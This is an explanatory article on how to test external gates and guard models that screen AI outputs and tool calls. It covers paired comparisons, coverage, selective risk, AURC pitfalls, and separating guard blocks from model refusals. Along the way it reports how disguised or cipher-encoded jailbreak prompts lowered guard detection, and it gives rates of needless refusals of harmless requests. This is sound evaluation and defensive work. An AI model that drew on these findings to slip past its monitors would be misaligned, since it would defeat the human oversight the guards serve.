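# How to test whether an external gate on AI outputs works: controlled comparisons on ambiguous inputs

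## What an external gating layer is and what a comparison can tell

An external gating layer, or gate, is a component outside an AI model that decides whether the model's output or proposed action goes ahead. Companies use gates to stop language models from giving harmful answers, to keep customer-service systems within company policy, and to prevent software agents from deleting files or leaking data. A gate may be a second model, a classifier or a few lines of ordinary code. Because it leaves the original model unchanged, evaluators can test the gate fairly directly by running the same model on the same inputs with and without it and comparing the results. The results are harder to interpret on ambiguous inputs, where more than one decision is defensible, than when everyone agrees which outputs were good.

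### Where a gate can sit

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one and appends it to the text. In sampling, the software picks at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, which removes most of that variation.

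The company that runs the service supplies part of the text that the model continues. This part is the system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You are the support assistant of a media company; never refund more than 50 euros." The system prompt changes how likely the model is to produce a given output, but it can't enforce the limit. If the model still writes out a refund of 80 euros, only something outside the model can stop the refund.

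A gate can act at several points. An input gate checks the request before the model reads it, and an output gate checks the finished answer before the user sees it. A model takes actions only by writing a "tool call", a line in an agreed format that other software carries out, so an action gate can check the call before the software executes it. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for a widely known toolkit, lists all of these positions and adds checks on retrieved documents and on the course of a conversation. OpenAI lets developers attach a check that runs before a tool does and can reject the call. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a setting for the company's programming agent, a classifier reviews every tool call for actions such as mass file deletion before the call runs.

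A gate's position limits the information it can use. An input gate cannot take into account whether the model would have declined the request by itself. An action gate receives the exact action and its arguments, and can check them against a database. The gate's design also matters, at least for speed and computation. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a method for compiling a company's written policy into fixed rules on tool calls. It compares these rules, on simulated airline tasks, with a language model that reads the dialogue and judges each state-changing call. The rules took about 3 microseconds per decision. The model-based verifier needed 347 extra model calls over 250 simulations and lengthened the average run by 74 per cent. Task success did not differ significantly, although the confidence interval (roughly five points either way for single attempts) is wide enough to include a moderate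 difference.

### One request, with and without a gate

Suppose a customer with a video plan and a music plan writes "cancel my subscription". Without a gate, the model reads the system prompt, the account record and the request, then writes a tool call that cancels one of the plans. If it gives the video plan a probability of 60 per cent and the music plan 40, then with sampling, about six in ten such customers would lose the video plan and four the music plan, whatever they had meant, and all of them would get the same fluent confirmation.

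Now put an action gate between the tool call and the billing system, and suppose that the model has proposed to cancel the video plan. The gate has two basic verdicts, pass and hold, and a hold comes in three forms:

- Pass: the billing system cancels the video plan, which is right only if the customer meant that one.
- Block: the cancellation does not happen and the customer gets a refusal. Nobody loses the wrong plan, and nobody gets what they came for.
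- Defer: the case goes to a member of staff, who looks at the account and decides.
- Ask: the customer gets a clarifying question, "the video plan or the music plan?", and the reply starts a new turn.

The best verdict depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrong cancellation costs the company 10 euros, a staff member's time costs 3 euros, and asking the customer a question costs the equivalent of 0.5 euros in lost patience. Passing then has an expected cost of 0.4 × 10 = 4 euros, so the gate should ask. If the model had put 97 per cent on the video plan, the expected cost of passing would be 0.3 euros, which is less than the cost of asking, so the gate should pass.

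*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces this reasoning to a rule that Chow published in 1970: if an error carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining a penalty of λ, answer only when the probability of the best answer is at least 1 − λ. In the example, λ is 0.05 for a question, so the threshold is 95 per cent. The calculations above assume that the staff member or the customer always decides correctly. Later work on "learning to defer" drops that assumption and defers only where the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for consulting the expert. All of these rules need probabilities that match how often the model is right. If it is right only half the time when it reports 97 per cent, the gate will pass many wrong cancellations.

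The choice between deferring and asking can change the outcome for the customer. *LAVOIR* (2026) describes one support conversation in which an existing decision model had a confidence of 0.12. The recommended use of that model is to hand the case to a person when confidence is below 0.85. LAVOIR, a model trained to pick questions, asked about the seller and then about the problem, skipped three questions whose answers would not have changed the decision, and routed the case to the correct team. This is a single case from LAVOIR's developers, so it illustrates the difference but does not measure it.

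Deployed products offer the same verdicts. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes automatic checks alongside a review step that pauses the run until a person or a policy approves the action. In Claude Code, Anthropic applies explicit "deny" and "ask" rules before the classifier runs. Deferring to a person is only as useful as the attention that person gives the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users rejected only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Nearly all of those requests may have been harmless, or people may have been approving them without checking.

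### Three kinds of layer under one name

Vendors sell different things as "guardrails". Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* describes software that lets a developer choose what happens when an output fails a check. The software can return nothing, send the output back to the model with a note on which criteria failed, or edit the text, for instance by deleting sentences that look invented. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes input checks that can reject or rephrase a request, as well as "dialog rails" that influence how the software prompts the model.

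For anyone who wants to measure an effect, these amount to three kinds of layer. A holding gate only passes or holds what the model wrote. A revision loop returns the output to the model, which writes another. A prompt-rewriting wrapper changes what the model reads in the first place, and may hold outputs as well. Figueiredo and Franceschi (2026), in *CogniConsole*, use the phrase "inference-time control" for a layer of this last sort, one that governs how the software frames the task and which context it selects. ("Inference time" is the moment of use, as opposed to training.)

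These types overlap in practice. Anthropic's classifier only blocks, but a block redirects the agent to a different approach, so over a whole task the two together work as a revision loop.

A holding gate can withhold a model's answers but cannot change them, so it cannot produce a right answer on any input where the model alone fails to give one. It can also lose right answers by holding them along with wrong ones. Suppose a model given 100 requests produces 80 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 5 needless refusals. A perfect holding gate would stop the 15 wrong answers, leaving 80 right answers, 15 holds and the same 5 needless refusals.

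Withholding an answer may help a lot, for example when it lets a customer keep the right subscription. But if a supplier reports 90 right answers where the model alone gave 80, some text must have changed, through revision, a different prompt or a second random draw. A clarifying question can add right answers only on the next turn, when the customer has supplied the missing fact and the model writes again.

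### A claim that needs a test, and the test

An informal online post of December 2025 proposed an inference-time control layer that would work with any model. The layer reads the model's confidence and computes the expected value of answering, asking a question, gathering more information or deferring, using penalties that the user sets. It lets the model answer only when answering is worth the risk. The author reported that with the layer, the model behaved more predictably, deferred on items where its confidence really was low, and gave better answers when it did answer.

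The post gives no figures for any of this and names no model, input set or baseline, though the baseline was presumably the model without the wrapper. The author did present it as a conceptual overview with initial observations, openly held back the equations, and asked whether anyone had tried something similar. Others had, in a line of work that starts with Chow. Lin and colleagues also cover methods that choose clarifying questions by the value of the information they would bring.

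The observations are weak evidence. A wrapper built to defer at low confidence will do so even if the confidence scores are worthless. Quality among the answered cases should improve whenever the scores carry some information, but that improvement doesn't show how much coverage (the share of inputs that get an answer) fell to achieve it. The post calls the wrapper an output filter, but gathering more information also gives the model new text to work from, so an improvement could come entirely from that text.

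The basic design for testing such a claim has two arms. The model runs alone in the ungated arm and behind the gate in the gated arm. Both arms use the same model, system prompt, sampling settings and inputs, so each input serves as its own control.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, carried this out with a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, under greedy decoding. The gate was Jev, a commercial decision model that returns a probability instead of text. They used 970 prompts, of which 720 carried the label "harmful" and 250 were safe requests, many with alarming vocabulary. Alone, the model answered 527 of the harmful prompts; behind an input gate that blocked anything Jev scored at 0.5 or more, it answered 17. Refusals of safe prompts rose from 3 to 27. Jev accounted for 24 of those and the model for the same 3 as before, just as the logical limit requires.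 The result was in fact guaranteed, since the researchers stored one response per prompt and applied each gate to the stored set, a procedure known as replay. (One of the three refusals was a counting error: the model had answered a question about pineapples joining political parties, and the keyword detector missed it.)

"Answered" here means that a reply got through, whether or not it did any harm. One of the researchers read 40 of the ungated replies to harmful prompts and found that 6 were safe. The drop from 527 to 17 therefore overstates the harm prevented, though hardly by enough to change the conclusion.

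A gate's accuracy as a classifier is easy to confuse with the end-to-end result, which measures what the whole system delivers. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) tested two decision models as gates that skip the language model when the retrieved documents look irrelevant. Its first version reported 45.1 and 57.7 per cent as the end-to-end result, but these were the gates' classification accuracies. The corrected result was that 97.9 per cent of answerable queries still got an answer, assuming that the language model answers correctly.

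The result of even a clean two-arm comparison may depend on the baseline, the inputs and the models tested. An experiment in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) bears on all three and is close to a tested counterpart of the December proposal. The task was to turn a request into a calendar entry with a date, start time, duration and attendees. In each request, between zero and four of these details were missing or unusable ("Jack's usual slot"). Sun's layer estimates whether the request is sufficient, and a fixed rule then either creates the entry or asks for more information. One baseline left that decision to the model inside a single prompt. Another tried again after each failure. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a valid entry.

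| Missing fields | Granite, prompt | Granite, layer | Llama 3, prompt | Llama 3, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 45% | 90% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

With two fields missing, the layer scored 25 points higher than the prompted Granite model and 100 points higher than the retry baseline, which failed on every incomplete request. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only the second will think far better of the layer. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also found that the result depended on the baseline when they tested a more elaborate gate that also reviewed some outputs. It refused fewer safe prompts than the simple gate (10 against 27), but when they retuned the simple gate to refuse only 10 as well, it let through fewer harmful prompts than the elaborate one.

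The inputs matter about as much. Sun's layer added nothing to Granite on complete requests but raised its result from 10 to 100 per cent when all four fields were missing, so the average gain depends on how many incomplete requests the test includes. The survey *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* found that benchmarks and models vary widely across the literature, which makes gains from different papers hard to compare.

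The layer did worst on Llama 3 when a single field was missing, a case it had handled perfectly on Granite. Sun traced the main failures to the wording of the questions. The layer correctly detected that the duration was missing and chose to ask, but the model then asked for the start time, which the request already contained. Restricting the questions to the missing fields raised the success rate to 100 per cent. With ten runs per scenario, the smaller differences in the table may be noise, but this fault was real, and testing on Granite alone would not have revealed it. The December post conjectures that stronger models will have better-calibrated confidence and therefore better gating, which experiments on three small models cannot test.

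## Errors stopped and good answers lost

When a gate holds an output, it either stops an error or loses a good answer, so an evaluator has to count both to measure the gate's effect. Most problems come from condensing the counts into a single figure, such as "a third fewer errors" or "100 per cent accurate". A gate that holds a third of outputs at random will, on average, let through a third fewer errors, and a gate can be 100 per cent accurate on the outputs it releases by releasing almost none.

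### The effect as a paired difference

The evaluator first fixes, for each input, whether the system should act or hold. Each arm's decision scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The gate's effect on one input is the gated score minus the ungated score. This difference is +1 where the gate corrected a wrong decision, −1 where it made a right one wrong, and 0 where it changed nothing. The gate's overall effect is the average of these differences.

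Suppose that out of N inputs, the model alone acts rightly on G and wrongly on E, and that the gate holds g of the good outputs and e of the errors. The main quantities are then:

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Coverage | (G − g + E − e) / N |
| Selective risk | (E − e) / (G − g + E − e) |
| Missed-error rate | (E − e) / E |
| False-hold rate | g / G |
| Effect on correct decisions | (e − g) / N |

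The last formula treats every hold that stopped an error as the right decision. If the input had a right answer and the model gave a wrong one, a hold prevents the harm but leaves the customer without the right answer, so those cases need a separate count.

Selective risk means little without coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that the two depend strongly on each other, since rejecting more inputs tends to lower both. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026), a study of gates that decide whether a medical image classifier's verdict stands or a doctor takes over, reports an extreme case. On one set of chest X-rays, a baseline rejection method was right about every image it accepted, but it rejected 95.95 per cent of them. By my calculation from the published percentages, it accepted 17 images out of 420.

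Seventeen correct verdicts in a row are compatible with a true error rate as high as 16 per cent. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting selective risk when a gate accepts fewer than 50 items. The result for DEGRE's gate is far more useful. The gate was right on 99.75 per cent of the images it accepted and rejected only 4.29 per cent.

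On another dataset, the same baseline rejected every image, and the results table lists its accuracy on accepted images as zero. That accuracy is undefined because there were no accepted images. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that selective risk is likewise undefined when coverage is zero.

### A worked example with 200 requests

Suppose an evaluator collects 200 requests worded like "cancel my subscription". In 100 of them, the account record makes clear what the customer wants (for example, only one plan is active), so the system should act. In the other 100, no available information makes this clear, so the system should hold, and the evaluator counts any action as wrong, even a lucky guess.

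In the settled group, the model alone acts correctly on 90 requests and needlessly holds back on 10. In the unsettled group, it wrongly acts on 60 and holds back on 40. The gate stops 42 of the 60 wrong actions and 8 of the 90 good ones. The last column gives the average result of a matched-rate random gate, which also holds 50 outputs but picks them at random.

| | Model alone | Real gate | Random gate |
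|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers delivered | 90 | 82 | 60 |
| Wrong actions | 60 | 18 | 40 |
| Right holds | 40 | 82 | 60 |
| Needless holds | 10 | 18 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 130 (65%) | 164 (82%) | 120 (60%) |
| Coverage | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Selective risk | 40% | 18% | 40% |

The gate adds 34 correct decisions, an increase of 17 percentage points. Its missed-error rate is 30 per cent (18 of 60), and its false-hold rate is about 9 per cent (8 of 90).

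The random gate stops 20 errors and loses 30 good answers, because 40 per cent of the model's 150 actions were wrong and a random draw picks errors in that proportion. Selective risk therefore stays at 40 per cent however many outputs the random gate holds. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, uses this constant risk as its random baseline. Wrong actions still fall from 60 to 40, so a supplier who reports only "a third fewer wrong actions" has not shown that its gate works better than a random one.

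The number of errors in a random draw varies, but 95 per cent of draws would stop between about 14 and 26. The real gate's 42 is far outside that range, so it must be using some information about which actions are wrong. (Whether the model would have done as well if its prompt had contained the gate's rules is a separate matter.)

### Chance and price

The two arms reach the same decision on 150 of the 200 inputs, so only the other 50 bear on the difference. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 42 to 8 if the gate were equally likely to correct a decision and to spoil one. This equals the probability of getting at least 42 heads or at least 42 tails in 50 tosses of a fair coin, about one in a million. The usual shortcut is to compare (42 − 8)² / (42 + 8) = 23.1 with 3.84, the value that chance exceeds 5 per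 cent of the time.

A confidence interval is more informative than the test. The standard error of the gain is √(42 + 8 − 34²/200) / 200, or 3.3 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 10.5 to 23.5 points. An evaluator who treated the paired arms as separate samples would get a wider interval, 8.5 to 25.5 points.

A significant McNemar result doesn't prove that the gate can tell good outputs from bad. Suppose a much worse model had taken 150 actions on such requests, of which 120 were wrong. A random gate that held 50 of them would stop 40 errors and lose 10 good answers on average, and McNemar's formula would give 18, which is highly significant. This gate would help only because most of the model's actions were wrong. Comparing the tested gate with a random one shows whether it does better than chance.

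Both calculations also assume that the inputs are independent. If the 200 requests were 50 situations in four wordings each, the interval would probably be too narrow. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, handle this with a paired bootstrap. They redraw whole cases at random, with all their questions, recompute the difference between two models, and repeat this 10,000 times to see how much the difference varies.

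In the gain of 17 points, a lost good answer has the same weight as an error. If a lost answer is k times as bad as an error, the gate is worth having as long as 42 is greater than 8k, which means k must be below 5.25. For the random gate, the limit is 20/30, or about 0.67. The 5.25 limit is a rough estimate because it is based on only eight false holds, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 2.5 to 11.

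*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses a score that weighs right answers against errors. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, an abstention counts as zero, and the total is divided by the number of inputs. The result equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ). In the example, the two arms score the same at τ = 0.16, where the reward for a right answer is 0.84/0.16 = 5.25 times the penalty for an error. This is the same break-even point in another form. At τ = 0.7, the model alone scores below zero, so the company would do better to switch it off than to run it without the gate.

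These prices apply to a gate that blocks answers. If the gate instead defers to staff or asks the customer, the eight good answers are only delayed, but each of the 50 holds has a cost. At the earlier prices of 10 euros for a wrong cancellation, 3 euros for staff time and 0.5 euros for a question, the gate prevents 420 euros in errors, and the holds cost 150 euros in staff time or 25 euros in questions. This assumes that the staff or customers then decide correctly.

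### Replay and fresh runs

With replay, the evaluator in the example needs to run the model only once. The stored set must contain each ungated output and whatever else the gate would have seen at that moment. Both arms use the same outputs, so any difference between them must come from the gate's verdicts. The evaluator can also use the stored set to test many gates and thresholds without running the model again.

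An evaluator who has stored a second model's answers can also calculate the effect of deferring to that model. Rafe and Das did this for such "cascades". They show that the gain over the first model alone equals the share of decisions passed on, multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the two models on those decisions. The same rule applies to the invented gate, which holds 25 per cent of the inputs. On those inputs, the share of right decisions rises from 16 to 84 per cent, so the gain is 0.25 × 68 = 17 percentage points.

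In one cascade, a small open model sorted requests to a virtual assistant and passed the quarter on which its confidence was lowest to Jev, the commercial decision model. The cascade was 92.7 per cent accurate, compared with 86.3 per cent for the small model alone and 91.3 per cent for Jev alone. The interval for the cascade's lead over Jev runs from −0.7 to 2.8 points. The cascade cost 43 per cent as much as Jev, so the evidence that it saves money is much better than the evidence that it is more accurate than Jev.

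Replay stops working once the gate changes what the model reads, because the store doesn't contain what the model would have written next. The number of fresh runs needed depends on the layer. If a revision loop returns the 50 held outputs to the model, only those inputs need fresh runs, and the others can keep their stored results. A wrapper that rewrites every prompt needs 200 fresh runs. In a task with many steps, everything after the first hold has to be run again, because a blocked action leaves the files or the account in a different state.

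Fresh runs introduce chance differences that replay avoids. If a model cancels the video plan 60 per cent of the time and the music plan 40 per cent, two runs on the same input will differ 48 per cent of the time even without a gate, so the gate will not be the cause of some differences between the arms.

### One gate, many thresholds

Most gates compute a score for each output and hold those on the wrong side of a threshold. The counts of 42 and 8 belong to one threshold only. With others, the same gate might do this:

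| Threshold | Errors stopped | Good answers lost | Coverage | Selective risk | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0 | 75% | 40% | 130 |
| Lenient | 23 | 2 | 62.5% | 30% | 151 |
| Middle | 42 | 8 | 50% | 18% | 164 |
| Strict | 57 | 43 | 25% | 6% | 144 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The curve falls as coverage shrinks if the gate is useful, and stays flat at 40 per cent if the gate is random.

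The break-even point compares a setting only with having no gate, and the table shows that another setting may be better. Suppose losing a good answer is as bad as letting through four errors. The middle setting still beats having no gate, since 42 − 4 × 8 = 10, but the lenient setting is better, since 23 − 4 × 2 = 15. Moving from lenient to middle stops 19 more errors and loses 6 more good answers, so it is worthwhile only if losing a good answer is less bad than letting through about 3.2 errors. An evaluator who tests a single threshold will find out whether the gate beats no gate, but may miss a better setting.

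Comparing two gates at one threshold each is even more likely to mislead. Suppose a rival gate has 25 per cent coverage and 10 per cent selective risk. The first gate's strict setting is safer, with 6 per cent risk at the same coverage, but a comparison with its middle setting, at 18 per cent, would make the rival look safer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that the usual metrics in research that trains language models to abstain describe one policy at its own coverage, so they can't fairly rank policies that answer different shares of the questions. It addresses this by comparing risk at matched coverage.

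*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea back to Chow's reject option of 1970. Chow's rule requires someone to set the penalties for an error and a rejection in advance. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener recast the problem as a trade-off between risk and coverage. A hospital and a shop can use the resulting curve to choose different trade-offs for the same gate.

Researchers often summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that this area estimates the expected risk if coverage were picked uniformly at random, which hardly any company would do. A company that needs at least 80 per cent coverage does not benefit from good performance at 50 per cent, yet *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes how a gate that is excellent at 50 to 70 per cent coverage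 and inferior at 80 can still have a favourable AURC.

The area also depends heavily on the few outputs ranked highest. It averages the selective risk of the top-ranked output, the top two, the top three and so on, so an error in the top-ranked output raises every term in the average. With 150 outputs, that error adds about eight times as much to the area as an error in the middle of the ranking.

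Readers also cannot safely compare areas across papers, because the area depends on the range of coverage it spans. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a reproduction of an earlier study, found that the original had not stated the range it used. The model in the original study had solved 63 per cent of 300 problems. For those problems, a perfect ranking would score about 0.01 if the area stopped at 73.7 per cent coverage, but about 0.08 over the full curve. The range also matters in the invented example, where the curve has to stop at 75 per cent because the model itself declines 50 requests.

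The area depends on both how often the model is wrong and how well the gate ranks its outputs. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes one correction, which rescales the area so that the scale runs from a random ranking to a perfect one. Another correction subtracts the area of a perfect ranking, but according to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), the result still depends on the model's accuracy. The same paper argues against averaging selective risk over thresholds at all.

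### An accurate gate can make a system worse

Evaluators usually test a gate as a classifier first, by checking its verdicts against labels. The invented gate gives the right verdict on 124 of the model's 150 actions, or 83 per cent. A better model might act on the same 90 settled requests but on only 10 of the unsettled ones. With the same error rates, the gate would then stop 7 wrong actions and lose 8 good ones. Its accuracy as a classifier would rise to 89 per cent, but the system would make one correct decision fewer than the model alone. The gate helps only when it stops more wrong actions than good ones, which depends on how many errors the model makes.

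*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and on 5,000 sets of model reasoning and final responses. Three large language models voted on the correct labels, and people intervened only where no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its label. The results therefore partly measure how well the guards agree with other language models.

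The guards differed widely in the kind of error they made. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 produced far more false alarms than missed unsafe texts, while LlamaGuard-4, WildGuard and several others did the opposite. Guards with opposite error patterns can still have similar F1 scores, which average precision (the share of a guard's alarms that are justified) and recall (the share of unsafe texts it catches). On final responses, LlamaGuard-2 scored 63.4 and LlamaGuard-4 scored 62.9.

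The most balanced guard on final responses was Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which missed 10.6 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 14.8 per cent of the safe ones. In TRACE, 45 per cent of final responses were unsafe, partly because two of the four models that wrote them had been altered to remove their tendency to refuse. Among 1,000 such responses, the guard would stop about 402 unsafe ones and block 81 safe ones. If only 1 per cent of a company's responses were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the guard would stop about 9 unsafe responses and block 146 safe ones per 1,000.

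The error rates may change. When users encoded their prompts, for example in a simple cipher, this guard's F1 score on the final responses fell from 86 to 35.

One response to an unreliable guard is to act only on the verdicts that are likely to be right. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict was correct. They considered a service whose operators are not allowed to read users' messages, so the predictors had to learn from public data and then work on a dataset outside their training data. The study covered 13 datasets and three guards, whose verdicts were wrong 33 to 44 per cent of the time.

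With the best predictor for each guard, a company that accepted at most 10 per cent wrong verdicts could keep between 23.8 and 36.1 per cent of the guard's verdicts and would have to send the rest to a stronger check. At 15 per cent risk, it could keep 37.5 to 52.0 per cent. These figures are probably optimistic, because they are the best points on curves drawn from the test data, whereas a company must choose its threshold before it knows which verdicts are correct. The 10 per cent includes both wrong passes and wrong blocks, so it is not the share of harmful outputs that reach users.

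The study also gives a clear reason not to rely on the area under the curve. One predictor, which used scrambled fingerprints of the messages to protect privacy, reduced the area by 18 to 35 per cent compared with no ranking. But at 10 per cent risk, it could keep only 14.4 per cent of one guard's verdicts and under 2 per cent of the other two's.

Rafe and Das tested how much work a gate can let through at a fixed risk. In their gates, a model picks one of several options, and the software acts on the choice if the model's confidence reaches a threshold. On 2,000 decisions from simulated office workflows, Jev and the open model Qwen3.6-27B were equally accurate, at 73 per cent. But at 5 per cent selective risk, the software could act on only 13 per cent of the decisions using Jev's confidence scores, compared with 42 per cent using Qwen's. The workflow labels came from another model, which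 gave the same label again only 73.5 per cent of the time, so some of the choices counted as errors are probably defensible. Both models were scored against the same labels, so this is unlikely to explain the threefold gap.

Coverage varied just as much between tasks for a single model. Jev could act on 93 per cent of requests to a virtual assistant with 150 possible destinations at the same risk, but its coverage on four social-science tasks combined was zero to two decimal places.

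When Rafe and Das chose Jev's threshold on separate data, as a company would have to, coverage on the assistant task was still 93 per cent and the actual risk was 4.9 per cent. On the workflows, the gate acted on 17 per cent, and the risk was 5.8 per cent, which was above the target.

A stricter procedure tests 50 thresholds fixed in advance and accepts one only if the calibration data make a risk above 5 per cent sufficiently unlikely. With at least 90 per cent probability, the resulting gate keeps the risk at or below 5 per cent on new data of the same kind. Under this procedure, Jev's coverage fell to 53 per cent on the assistant task and 8 per cent on the workflows.

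A gate that meets its risk target on ordinary inputs may perform much worse when it also receives other kinds of input. The assistant test included 200 out-of-scope requests, which fitted none of the 150 destinations. With a threshold set for about 5 per cent risk on the 600 ordinary requests, Jev's gate let through 92 per cent of those, but it also sent 31 per cent of the out-of-scope requests to a destination. Counting these misrouted requests as errors raises selective risk on the whole set to about 14 per cent. A gate built on another decision model, Kev-9B, let through only 61 per cent of the ordinary requests and 1.5 per cent of the out-of-scope ones, for a combined risk of about 6 per cent. Giving Jev an explicit "out of scope" option cut the share of out-of-scope requests it misrouted from 31 to 19.5 per cent, with almost no loss of coverage on ordinary requests.

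## Whether the gate or the model produced the result

In a gated system, either the gate or the model behind it can decline a request. In the example with 200 cancellation requests, the gated system took no action on 100. The gate held the model's action on 50 of these, and the model did not attempt an action on the other 50. If a supplier reported "100 risky requests stopped", most readers would credit the gate with all 100. This mistake is easiest to make with gates that screen harmful requests, because developers already train most language models to refuse such requests.

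### Counting the two kinds of refusal

When a gate blocks a request, the software usually replaces the model's answer with a fixed message such as "This request cannot be processed", so no response can be both a gate block and a model refusal. Evaluators who run the gate know the message's exact wording and can count blocks with a plain text search of stored responses. The model's refusals vary in wording, so a person or another language model has to identify them among the remaining responses.

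The search must look for the gate's exact message, because models often refuse in stock phrases and a search for similar wording would count some of the model's refusals as the gate's. A gate that asks clarifying questions may have no fixed wording, in which case the software has to log each verdict.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used this method on WildGuard, an open guard model. They placed it in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and gave each system 100 harmful prompts per setting. The settings differed in what the guard could read.

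| What the guard could read | Blocks by the guard | Refusals by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of the request | 0 | 91 and 36 | 0% |
| The message as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the message | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

In the last two settings, the senders had disguised their requests. The models received the same inputs in both, so the guard's share rose because the guard's input changed. A guard in real use would receive only the message as sent, so the 99 per cent can occur only in a test. Attack success (the share of responses that a judging model labelled harmful) was between 25 and 48 per cent in the second setting and 1 per cent in the third. Someone who saw only those rates would probably conclude that the guard had become better at detecting attacks.

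Systems with similar refusal totals can also have guards that contribute very different shares of the refusals. On InternVL3, the system refused 100 of 100 requests with a guard that could read the whole input, and 91 with WildGuard, which could not read the request. The first guard produced 99 of the 100 refusals, and WildGuard produced none of the 91.

Zhang and colleagues chose this analysis after collecting the data, so they registered two predictions and tested them on 20 further combinations. Both predictions held. A full repeat of the last two settings gave nearly the same counts. The counts of the model's refusals are less certain than the counts of the guard's blocks. A guard that blocks nothing should leave the model's answers unchanged, yet InternVL3 refused 91 requests behind such a guard and 75 of the same requests with no guard. The difference presumably comes from the judging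 or from variation between runs.

With a hosted model, the provider's filter can add another source of refusals. For one kind of disguised request, the filter returned empty responses to 82 to 93 per cent of prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers' judge counted those as refusals. The share calculation avoided such filters by using open models.

The researchers stress that the share is a share of the system's refusals, not of the harm it prevents. A system can be safe even when its guard contributes nothing, because the model itself refuses. Refusals also don't always prevent harm. In one combination, 13 of the 34 responses counted as refusals by the model also contained harmful content, because the model declined and then partly answered.

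Other evaluations also separate detection from harm. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) separately measures how often a malicious instruction gets past the guard and how often harm follows, since the agent sometimes fails to carry out the instruction. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) interprets its detection rate as attack prompts detected, not harmful outputs prevented, after a manual audit found that the labels of two standard benchmarks did not reliably track actionable harm. One of the two was HarmBench, which Zhang and colleagues also used. Zhang and colleagues had four models score some of their stored responses, and the comparisons went in the same direction under all four, but the rates differed by a factor of two to four.

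### Share and added effect

Suppose a gate in front of a model blocks 80 of 100 bad requests, and the model alone would have refused 70 of those 80. The gate gets credit for 80 refusals but adds only 10. If the model also refuses 15 of the 20 requests that the gate passes, the whole system refuses 95. The gate gets credit for 84 per cent of those refusals (80 of 95), although the model alone would have refused 85 of the 100 requests.

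Suppose another gate blocks only 10 requests, all of which the model would have answered, and the model refuses 85 of the rest. This system also refuses 95 requests, and its gate also adds 10 refusals, but the gate's share is 11 per cent. The share is therefore a poor measure of what a company would lose by removing the gate.

An input gate blocks some requests before the model receives them, so the evaluator can't measure the gate's added effect from the gated arm alone. The evaluator also has to send those requests to the model without the gate. The added effect is the paired difference in right decisions between the two arms, counting a refusal of a bad request as a right decision.

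Zhang and colleagues report a real case similar to the invented one. They placed Llama Guard 3 in front of two models, and it blocked 81 of the same 100 harmful requests for each. It accounted for 84 per cent of the refusals with InternVL3 and 89 per cent with Pixtral. Without the guard, however, InternVL3 refused 96 of these requests and Pixtral only 14. With the guard in place, attack success fell from 45 to 9 per cent on Pixtral but stayed at 5 per cent on InternVL3. The guard may still be useful with InternVL3, because a test with only five successful attacks to prevent could hardly have shown a benefit.

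The same comparison applies to good requests that the system refuses. WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests and 78 of 100 benchmark requests that were also harmless but chosen to be hard to tell from harmful ones. The model might have refused some of these anyway, and only the ungated arm shows how many.

An output gate leaves a better record than an input gate because the model has already written its answer when the gate holds it. If the software stores the held answers, an evaluator can check which were refusals or harmless. An input gate has to decide without knowing how the model would answer. In *Safe responses matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) consider this the root cause of needless refusals by guards.

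The comparison works only if the gate is the sole difference between the arms. *MCPHunt* (2026), a study of how agents carry data between services, corrected an earlier claim partly for this reason. The submitted version reported a replay over 3,615 stored runs in which a guard cut unsafe writes to zero for four of five models. The researchers later found nothing that reproduces those figures. Their actual evidence came from live runs of one model, and the 387 guarded cases differed from their unguarded counterparts in several ways besides the guard. They now present the result as an observed difference, not an estimate of the guard's effect.

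### Gates with several stages

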